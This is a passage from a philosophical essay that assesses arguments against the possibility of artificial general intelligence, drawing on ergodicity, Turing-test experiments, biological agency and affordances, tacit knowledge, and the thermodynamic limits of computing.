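Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, its parts depend on one another, and several forces act on it at once. A flow of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, its behaviour varies with context, and its set of possible states keeps changing. Some of these properties come from thermodynamics, which an earlier version of the argument from 2021 relied on more directly. The properties apply to inanimate nature as well as organisms, so the argument does not depend on anything peculiar to life. Both authors are materialists, so it does not depend on an immaterial mind either.

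The requirement premise, which comes between steps 4 and 5, is that a machine can be intelligent only if it runs an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith support it with the examples of neurological disease and intoxication, where a fault in one part of the brain is enough to impair thought. But a part that one design needs may be unnecessary in another. A broken fuel pump stops a petrol car, for example, but electric cars run without one.

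### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that changes with time t, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the long-run average within a single history, and E[X] is the average across all histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who roll it once each.

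Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But someone who keeps playing will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5 per cent.

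After 100 rounds, the mean across all possible players is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake, while the typical player has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. A player needs at least 56 wins to end with more than the stake, and about 86 per cent of players win fewer. More than nine-tenths of the mean comes from the fewer than two players in a thousand who win 65 rounds or more.

A process that is not ergodic can still be modelled, although anyone who uses the wrong average will badly misjudge it. Two multipliers and a fair coin describe this gamble completely. A program could infer both multipliers and the coin's odds from a few hundred rounds, because the factor applied in each round is ergodic even though the player's wealth is not.

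Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this and warn that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its regularity. That may be true, but then they need an argument that irregularity prevents modelling, which ergodic theory doesn't provide. Their everyday example has the same problem. They write that every molecule in a bottle of water at rest is equally likely to be anywhere over time, and that heating the bottle destroys this property. But a cook can predict when a pan of water will boil without tracking individual molecules.

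### Past data and future situations

Step 3 also relies on the statistics of machine learning. Suppose a spam filter misfiles 20 of the 1,000 emails its developers trained it on. Its *empirical risk*, the average error on those examples, is 2 per cent. Its *true risk* is its average error on all the emails the same source could produce. Developers cannot measure the true risk directly, but they can estimate it with emails they kept out of training.

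The estimate holds as long as future emails come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of email in the same proportions. When spammers change their tactics, the distribution changes. This is called *distribution shift*, and after it happens, a low empirical risk no longer guarantees a low error rate on new emails. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence always operates under distribution shift. In their view, people and their surroundings keep producing situations that were not in any training data, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

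But a process can fail to be ergodic without any shift. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and another that does so one time in ten, and someone draws one at random and keeps tossing it. The share of heads will approach either 90 or 10 per cent, while the average over all possible histories is 50 per cent, so the process is not ergodic. Yet the coin's odds never change after the draw, and someone who has seen a hundred tosses can guess the next one correctly nine times in ten.

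Human life does shift, but the damage depends on the size of the shift. If one email in twenty next year is of a new kind and the filter misclassifies all of these, its error rate rises from 2 per cent to about 7. The filter has lost its guarantee but is still useful, and its developers can retrain it. To prove that modelling is impossible, and not just that it lacks a guarantee, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the shifts in human life are always too large or too fast for any learner to keep up.

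People would then fail as well. A person also has only past experience to go on, her own and whatever evolution built into her, and she faces the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they call intelligence. That names the ability without explaining it. "Without any preparation" also seems too strong, since people cope with a new situation much better after years of related ones. Most importantly, they concede that a physical system with a limited past can cope with an unpredictable world. Their argument then rests entirely on the claim that nobody can give a computer whatever the brain has.

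### Two objections from theory

One objection appeals to what neural networks can represent. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year. Universal approximation means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some such network stays within that margin over the whole range. Roughly, each hidden unit adds a bend, and enough bends can follow any curve, as enough short straight lines can follow a circle. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, then a large enough network can represent it.

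Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would ever find it. The Ingenia theorem concerned the same gap between representing a behaviour and learning it.

They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas the real world is open and human behaviour may not be a stable function. These points are weaker. A person takes in only a finite amount of information in a lifetime. The right answer to a question may change from day to day, but if it depends on earlier events, a designer can include those events in the input.

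The other objection comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could calculate by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because a classical computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems.

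A brain is a physical system. In quantum mechanics, the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

turns the present state of a closed system into its state after a time t. H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energies, and ħ is a constant of nature. Given H and the starting state, a quantum computer could therefore simulate the brain to any desired precision.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They also object that no one could write down H for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain or measure their starting state, let alone do the same for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

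The practical point is sound, because nobody is going to build an AI by measuring 10²⁶ particles. But Landgrebe and Smith give up much of their thesis when they write that they do not claim the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable "once known". The obstacle is then missing information about the brain, which rules out only a plan to copy one. Their last point is also puzzling, because a faithful simulation of a working brain, supplied with sights and sounds, would respond to an open environment as well as the original does, even though neither could forecast that environment.

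### Impossible, or not yet known

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, made a related criticism of the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He distinguishes an epistemic sense in which people "cannot" model complex systems, meaning that no method is currently known, from a logical sense, meaning that no method can exist. The book claims logical impossibility and gives the halting problem as its example of a mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in it. The book instead surveys existing methods and gives reasons why each falls short.

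The book argues that new mathematics could succeed only through a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus. Citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, it says that leaders in the field have ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. He seems right. The argument supports a claim about present mathematics, which is much weaker than the "never" in the book's title.

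He also notices that the book defines a complex system almost as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. If so, calling the brain complex assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The book cites a textbook on complex systems by Thurner, Hanel and Klimek, but that textbook describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

The book's nearest thing to a proof is its claim that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will drift away from reality exponentially. Weather forecasts drift this way because small errors in today's measurements grow from day to day. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, themselves compare the best that machines can do with a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. But forecasters correct the drift with fresh measurements, and a machine in a conversation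 gets fresh information with every reply. Drift would be a more serious problem for a machine that had to predict a particular person's exact words next week than for one that only has to say something a sensible person might say.

Rapaport develops this point by distinguishing simulation from emulation. In his usage, one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. He doubts that AGI requires emulation, because there is no generic human brain to emulate, and because human abilities cover a range and a machine only needs to fall within it. He also doesn't think the model has to be complete. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly worse than one who knew only the temperature and pressure. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is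 long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly respond that they ask for an adequate model, not a perfect one. In one of their examples, an inadequate machine answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question. In places they do demand more, such as when they say that self-driving cars must be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. But if adequacy is the standard, we need experiments to find out how often machines respond inadequately compared with people.

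Rapaport's criticism leaves open whether AGI is possible, since an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. He thought that the language models of the time, such as ChatGPT, only appeared to understand, and that they might need to be combined with programs that reason explicitly about common sense.

### Machines in conversation

Conversation is the subject on which Landgrebe and Smith made their most testable predictions. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that mathematical models of human dialogue are impossible, that AGI requires human-like dialogue, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They named three "insurmountable hurdles":

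- Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
- It varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough training data.
- Much of its meaning is implicit, so a machine cannot learn to interpret it from the words alone.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the first hurdle with a conversation between Mary and Jack. Mary's seventh remark sends Jack back to her third, which reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. His answer makes sense to him, but she cannot see what prompted it. Landgrebe and Smith call such steps "erratic" and compare them to radioactive decay, which is purely random. The comparison doesn't help their argument, because the decay rate for a large number of atoms is very regular, even though nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay. The same paper cites radioactive decay as something that differential equations describe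 adequately. Mary could not have predicted Jack's answer either, and she can still carry on the conversation.

The evidence in 2019 supported Landgrebe and Smith. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce gave bland and repetitive answers that, they thought, would immediately show any user that it was not human. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to manage stereotyped exchanges such as booking a haircut, but they wrote that in open conversation most people "will rapidly sense" that a machine is not normal.

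Jones and Bergen (2025) tested that expectation in a controlled experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both tried to appear human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

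In some games, the researchers told two of the language models to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. In other games, the models had no such instructions. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators mistook the machine for the person.

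| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If the interrogators had been guessing, every figure would be near 50 per cent. They did much better than that against ELIZA, so they could detect a machine, but they did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with the persona. This result also meets the standard Turing set in 1950, which was that interrogators should be wrong about a machine as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. The often-quoted figure of 70 per cent after five minutes was, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, a separate forecast about machines around the year 2000.

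The games were short, however, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who said something bizarre, or told the model to ignore its instructions, were right most often. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a machine seems, which is not the same as intelligence.

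A later experiment tried to make imitation harder by moving it to a smaller language and culture. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would beat chance. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, the result is compatible with judges who are correct about two-thirds of the time, but it gives no sign that they could quickly tell the machine from the human.

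Discussions among several people seem somewhat harder to fake. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly identified the human discussion 61 per cent of the time. The length of the discussion made no significant difference.

Machines did far worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine speech systems from 2025, and 397 listeners made 2,968 judgements about who was human. The listeners judged the machines to be human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human in 87 per cent of the English recordings and 70 per cent of the Chinese ones.

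This supports Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, but not their reasons for it. They expected machines to fail at interpreting context, whereas Li and colleagues found that the systems came close to human level in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said. Flat rhythm and intonation, a lack of hesitations and breaths, and unconvincing emotion revealed that the systems were machines. However, the recordings mostly lasted between 20 and 60 seconds, so they hardly tested whether a machine can follow a long conversation.

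Landgrebe and Smith would probably answer that they meant a different kind of dialogue. In 2019, long before these results, they rejected Turing's test as a criterion for AGI and set four stricter conditions. The conversation may be of any length, and the human must be able to pursue his or her purposes without the special effort people make with machines. It must go beyond question and answer. It must be spoken, and the machine must see the person and respond to gestures and expressions.

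No experiment described here meets all four conditions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) lists similar limits on the text-based tests, in which the judges were strangers to the people they talked to and the conversations lasted only minutes. It adds that experienced judges detect machines better, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the listeners most familiar with AI were 79 per cent accurate and the least familiar 64 per cent, while Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often.

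These experiments contradict the forecast of rapid detection, at least for short text conversations, but they do not refute the impossibility claim. Landgrebe and Smith now expect machines to fail on fresh material because, they say, machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. The experiments contradict this reason too, since almost every conversation of a few dozen words is such a sequence. Landgrebe and Smith could restrict the claim to radically new situations, but they would then have to say how new a situation must be and show that people handle it better than machines do.

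Their four conditions give the claim a clear test. They wrote in 2019 that a machine that met these conditions would provide "strong evidence" of AGI, so a machine that could see, speak and keep up its side of an unscripted conversation for hours would count against their claim.

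## Arguments from living organisms and tacit knowledge

Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies to storms as much as to people, but other authors rest their case on something they think only living things can do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can discover new affordances. An affordance is an opportunity for action that an object offers a particular agent. A screwdriver offers an adult a way to drive screws and a baby something to chew. The idea also covers obstacles, such as a locked door. The psychologist James Gibson introduced it in the 1960s.

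### The screwdriver and the paint tin

The argument has six steps.

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to improvise, which means finding uses for objects that nobody has pointed out to it.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver also opens paint tins, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows, and new uses appear as people acquire new goals.
3. No use follows logically from another. Someone who knows that a screwdriver can wedge a door can't deduce that it will open a tin.
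4. An algorithm works only with the categories and relations that its makers gave it, openly or by implication. It can recombine these but can't go beyond them.
5. An algorithm therefore can't discover a truly new use, and only organisms can.
6. AGI is therefore out of reach for any AI that runs on algorithms.

Roli and colleagues call the uses of an object "indefinite", meaning that nobody can state them beforehand, whether or not there are infinitely many. They compare a program to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only in ways the manufacturer fixed. If someone also has a knife and a roll of tape, nobody can say in advance what they might build.

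The argument covers robots as well as software, because an algorithm controls the robot. It doesn't cover non-algorithmic machines, and Roli and colleagues mention devices built from living cells as one possibility.

Steps 2 and 3 seem right, because a complete list of uses for a screwdriver would have to anticipate every future situation where someone might use one, such as prying open a lid or forcing a lock. The argument first goes wrong at step 4.

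### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

A program can produce an answer without having a list of answers. Nobody has listed every possible photograph of a cat or written down a rule that picks them out, but trained networks recognise cats in new photographs because training gives them a function that accepts any picture. Similarly, a machine that improvises needs a way to judge whether this tool would work on this lid, but it doesn't need an inventory of everything the tool could do.

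Simple mechanics is enough to work out that a screwdriver can open a paint tin. Suppose a 20-centimetre screwdriver rests on the rim of the tin, with 5 millimetres of its tip under the lid. The longer arm of this lever is 39 times the length of the shorter one, so a push of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, lifts the lid with a force of 780 newtons, about the weight of an 80-kilogram man. A program that knows the screwdriver's length and stiffness can work this out even if nobody has told it that screwdrivers open tins. It deduces the new use from physical properties rather than from another use, so step 3 is true but doesn't prevent the deduction.

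Roli and colleagues partly accept this. They say a planning program could find a new use for an object if it had a description of the object's relevant properties, a rule about what such properties can do, and the fact that the target is the right kind of thing. They object that somebody has to supply all this, so the discovery isn't new.

A learning system can pick up much tacit knowledge from data. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the designers still implicitly fix the program's categories through the form of the data and the measure of success. They are right, but such a limit can still leave an enormous number of possibilities open. For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Anything such an image shows about a screwdriver is a pattern in its pixels, and the designers need not have thought of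 that pattern.

People have fixed inputs too. Each human eye sends signals to the brain through roughly a million nerve fibres, and people don't grow new senses when they encounter a new object. If fixed inputs prevented a system from finding new uses for objects, they would prevent humans from doing so as well. Roli and colleagues would reply that organisms are not algorithms. But they draw that conclusion partly from the impossibility of listing affordances, so using it to defend that step would be circular.

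Roli and colleagues also set too high a standard for general intelligence. They compare their result with Gödel's theorem and with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model captures everything an organism can do. They add that a model can always be extended to include a behaviour it missed. This suggests that for every use of a screwdriver, there is a program that could find it. They deny that one program could find every use, but AGI only has to match people, and no person finds every use either.

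Their discussion of robots contains a better argument. Their robot has an engine block and must crack a coconut, but a robot that has a screwdriver and must open a tin faces the same difficulty. It may discover by fumbling about that the screwdriver is thin and stiff, but it would still need some way to know that this matters and the colour of the handle doesn't. If the job takes several steps, the robot may get no sign of progress until the lid comes off, and success then depends on luck.

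This argument is about search, and its strength depends on what the robot has already learned. With 1,000 possible actions at each of three steps, a blind search has a billion sequences to try. If experience with other tools narrows each step to ten sensible actions, only 1,000 sequences remain. The robot needs good expectations, as any learner does, and Roli and colleagues don't show that it can't acquire them.

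### Experiments on improvisation

Psychologists test improvisation by asking people for unusual uses of a common object. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this task to 256 people and three chatbots in *Best Humans Still Outperform Artificial Intelligence in a Creative Divergent Thinking Task* (2023), using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, in human ratings of creativity and on a computer measure of how remote each idea was from the object. The best human ideas still matched or beat the chatbots' ideas.

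Naming a use for an object is easier than making it work, and the internet already contains many lists of uses for common objects such as rope. *MacGyver* (Yufei Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with people on more than 1,600 practical problems that call for using objects in unusual ways. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. People did well on familiar tasks and worse on those that needed specialist knowledge.

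In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Mengdi Xu and colleagues (2023) connected a language model to real robots. A four-legged robot used a surfboard to bridge the gap between two sofas and walked across, and a robot arm joined magnetic blocks into a stick to press a button that was out of reach. The researchers described each scene to the model in words, which made it easier to notice what was useful.

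An older experiment involved no language. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated teams play hide-and-seek, with rewards only for hiding or finding. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then began climbing on top of boxes and riding them to the barricade, which the researchers hadn't known their simulation allowed.

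If a use counts as new when the designers neither foresaw nor rewarded it, then box-riding is new and step 5 is false. Roli and colleagues would say that box-riding was surprising but not new. They make the same point about chess programs, whose moves surprise people but still follow from the rules, and about Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve. The organisms can exploit a "new" food source only because the programmers had made it a possible food.

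By that standard, opening a tin with a screwdriver isn't new either, since it follows from the laws of mechanics. Roli and colleagues could reply that the laws of physics don't fix everything that organisms do. But a robot handling physical objects is subject to the same laws as a person, so nobody can dismiss its successes by saying that a programmer wrote its world.

The language models in these experiments are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the limits of AI. Their successes are some evidence against the claim that no algorithm could ever improvise, though a stricter test would use a newly built object that nobody had written about. Even then, Roli and colleagues could object that the machine had solved a problem framed by someone else. A researcher decided that the robot should cross from one sofa to the other, and the robot had no reason of its own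 to go there.

### Goals of their own

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops this objection into a theory of what separates organisms from machines. The theory starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes its own proteins and the membrane that encloses them. The membrane maintains the conditions the proteins need to fold and work, and the proteins help to make more membrane. Biologists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. Like a cell, a candle flame lasts only while energy flows through it, but it lacks organisational closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

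Jaeger thinks goals come from this need for constant self-repair. A bacterium that stops finding food will fall apart, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone observes it. He claims that bacteria have something at stake, not that they think. A program has nothing at stake, in his view, because people build its computer, supply its electricity and choose its target.

He adds that engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines, whereas an organism's instructions and body are inseparable. He also argues that organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. Chess is a small world despite its countless positions, because the rules settle which moves are legal in each one. Someone with a half-painted wall and a stuck paint-can lid first has to decide whether the problem is the lid, the choice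 of paint, or the decision to paint the room at all.

Jaeger defines general intelligence by seven abilities, which include setting one's own goals and dealing with ill-defined situations. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. But even a machine that beat everyone at every task it received would not meet his definition if it never set its own goals. He calls AGI "extremely unlikely" in the present framework, and expects that if anyone creates it, it will come from a biology laboratory.

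This argument makes two claims. The first, about agency, is that present AI systems don't produce themselves and have no goals that arise from doing so. This seems true, and no test score could refute it, because it concerns how a system is organised. The second, about capability, is that a system without such goals can't do what people do. Only the second claim conflicts with the possibility of human-level AI, if "human-level" is defined by performance.

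The link between them is relevance. A screwdriver has endless properties, including its smell and its distance from the moon, and Jaeger thinks that only a being with something at stake can pick out the ones that matter. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. The difficulty is real, but a goal supplied from outside can also make some properties relevant. A decorator's apprentice may use a screwdriver to open a paint tin only because his employer told him to. The screwdriver's stiffness matters for his task, as it would for a robot's, because a floppy tool won't lift the lid.

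Part of the objection still holds, because choosing worthwhile problems is itself a skill. A good decorator may notice damp in a wall and refuse to paint until someone has repaired it. If machines lack this kind of judgement, they should do worse than people when both receive an open-ended brief and must decide what needs doing. That comparison would be a fair test of the capability claim, though it wouldn't show whether the machine cared about the work.

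Roli and colleagues admit that if no experiment could distinguish real agency from a good imitation, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things than an algorithmic one does. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but it doesn't show any limit on what machines can do.

### How the argument changed in 2026

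Jaeger makes the distinction between solving and finding problems more openly in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026). He says that if intelligence means solving problems, current AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour. But he thinks machines lack the judgement to see which problems are worth solving. He allows that someone might eventually build a device with such judgement, though with a radically different design.

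In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger (2026) also applies the argument about lists to the brain. In a well-known thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial devices that do the same job, and the conclusion is that the mind would survive. Jaeger replies that nobody can draw up a finite list of everything a neuron might do, so nobody can know that the replacement does the same job. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who treats the thought experiment as proof, but it doesn't show that the replacement would fail. In the interview, Jaeger calls that an empirical question, though he is "pretty sure" that it would fail at some point. Either way, a machine doesn't need to copy neurons to think as well as a person.

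A larger change appears in a paper that Roli wrote with other colleagues. The 2022 paper had concluded that algorithms can't perform some of the behaviour of organisms. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, say that by "non-computable" they don't mean that simulation is impossible. They mean that an algorithmic description leaves out how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence. They separate three claims that the word can express:

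- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can describe the system completely.
- Computational models may predict the system's behaviour but fail to explain its meaning or autonomy.

Only the first of these would stop a computer from doing what people do. Rubin and colleagues leave it open, but their support for it is weak. They argue that the halting problem proves Rosen right if a computation must finish after a finite number of steps. But many ordinary programs, such as web servers, keep running until something stops them. The 2022 paper explicitly counted such programs as algorithms, so this argument fails on its definition.

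Rubin and colleagues also describe protein folding as essentially non-algorithmic. They point out that AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes, relies on structures that laboratories have already measured, and that its predictions are imperfect. AlphaFold can still be very useful despite these limitations. It is a good example of a system that learned to predict something without anyone giving it a complete theory.

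The paper is more up to date on language models than its predecessor. It acknowledges that memory, tools and feedback give recent systems a limited resemblance to organisational closure. But according to Rubin and colleagues, these loops pass information around without rebuilding the machinery that sustains them. That is a clear criterion for self-production, but a model that fails it could still work out how to open the paint tin.

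Some researchers who share much of this biological outlook distinguish less sharply between organisms and machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and want researchers to test for each instead of treating agency as all or nothing. They intend these distinctions to apply to artificial systems too. *Closing the Loop* (2024) objects that Jaeger and his co-authors equate computation with Turing machines and conventional computers, and ignore less conventional kinds of computation. An AI system might therefore have some features of agency and lack others, or gain the missing ones on different hardware.

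### Tacit knowledge from Dreyfus to Denning

The argument from tacit knowledge is older. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, such as how to recognise a friend's face or keep a bicycle upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against AI, beginning in 1965 and most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand, but Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A beginner with a screwdriver may think about angle and pressure, while an experienced joiner feels when a screw is about to slip. Dreyfus thought this kind of skill depends on having a body, human needs and a place in a shared culture.

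Later experience supported much of Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules. Neural networks avoid such rules by learning from examples, and Dreyfus recognised early that this was significant. In "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", published in *Daedalus* in 1988, he and his brother Stuart found networks more promising than rules, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do without something like a human body and culture. By then, their argument had moved close to the one Jaeger makes now.

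The computer scientist Peter Denning revives the case in *Turing's Mistake* (2026), arguing that AI has been on the wrong path since Turing suggested in 1950 that intelligence could exist without a body. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he identifies five areas of tacit knowledge that machine learning does not capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

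His central argument is what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only with data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in a physical form. He argues that tacit knowledge can't be encoded this way, so machines can't have it, and that they can't reach human level without it. One of his examples is Cyc, a project that set out in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, or about 1,700 for every day of work, and it still couldn't make programs behave like experts.

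Cyc shows how badly writing everything down can fail, but not that machines can't acquire the same knowledge in another way. Denning also mentions a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. But pupils become virtuosos by listening, copying and practising for years. The teacher's inability to explain the skill doesn't prevent the pupil from learning it, so that inability alone can't prevent a machine from learning it either.

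Machines have already learned many things that people can't explain. A column in Communications of the ACM points out that programmers failed to write rules for recognising faces, voices and objects, and that learning systems succeeded once they had enough labelled examples. These systems store what they learn as numbers that set the strength of connections in a network. These numbers count as an encoding in Denning's sense, even though no person wrote them or could read them. The column criticises AI researchers for now relying too heavily on tacit learning and neglecting knowledge that people can state, which is almost the opposite of Denning's complaint.

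It also describes how such learning can go wrong. A commercial system for detecting skin cancer misjudged harmless moles when surgeons had drawn marks on the skin beside them, which a doctor would have known to ignore. Examples can therefore teach a machine an unintended pattern and leave out knowledge that people take for granted. This supports a cautious version of Denning's view, that a machine's learned skill is unreliable in situations that are hard to foresee, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent.

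Table tennis provides a direct test of Denning's claim about performance skills, because players react faster than they can reason and can't fully describe what they do. David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) that their robot won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and a little over half of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. The robot was well short of mastery, but it acquired a skill of the kind that Denning thinks nobody can communicate to a machine.

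He could also answer that even a robot that imitated a violinist couldn't grasp how the musician feels when playing. This may well be true, and it matters if the question is whether machines understand music. But like Jaeger's point about agency, it doesn't limit how well the robot could play.

Denning concedes that neural networks will form a tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to understand. He thus seems to give up the premise that tacit knowledge can't exist in a machine. He still claims that the machine's version will differ from the human one, and describes the two sides as "aliens across an uncrossable divide". Some of Polanyi's followers see less of a divide. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, finds strong similarities between the structures of human tacit knowing and neural networks.

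Even if Denning is right about the difference, machines could reach the same level as people by different means. The difference will matter more for some tasks than others, and he is too pessimistic about at least one. He predicts that language models won't achieve the aim of the Turing test, which he describes as machine thought that nobody can distinguish from human thought. Jones and Bergen's results for GPT-4.5, published the year before his book, contradict this for short text conversations.

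## Arguments from energy and thermodynamics

Some critics accept that a machine could think as well as a person, but doubt that anyone could power it. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while supercomputers that simulate small pieces of brain tissue draw hundreds of kilowatts. Arguments based on this gap are easier to check than arguments about agency or tacit knowledge because they require numerical estimates.

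### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one step in computing, erasing information. Rolf Landauer calculated this minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory stores one bit, a 0 or 1, as the position of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The left half means 0 and the right half means 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on.

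1. The machine removes the partition, so the molecule can wander through the whole volume V.
2. It then pushes a piston in from the right until only the left half is open to the molecule. The box stays at temperature T throughout.
3. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The piston therefore does work

 W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

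4. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all this work leaves the box as heat.

At 300 kelvins, a warm room, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is the Landauer limit.

The result doesn't depend on using a gas. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, and erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires entropy elsewhere to rise by at least as much, and at temperature T that usually means releasing kT ln 2 of heat. Some philosophers have described devices that seem to erase a bit without this entropy increase. Bennett (2011) examines two of them in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* and finds the missing increase where two different histories lead into the same state.

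The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that replaces 3 and 5 with their sum can't recover them from the 8, but if it keeps the 3, it can subtract and get the 5 back. Bennett explains that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps if the computer keeps a copy of its input. In principle, each step can then use as little energy as anyone likes if the machine runs slowly enough, so no known law sets a minimum energy for such a computation.

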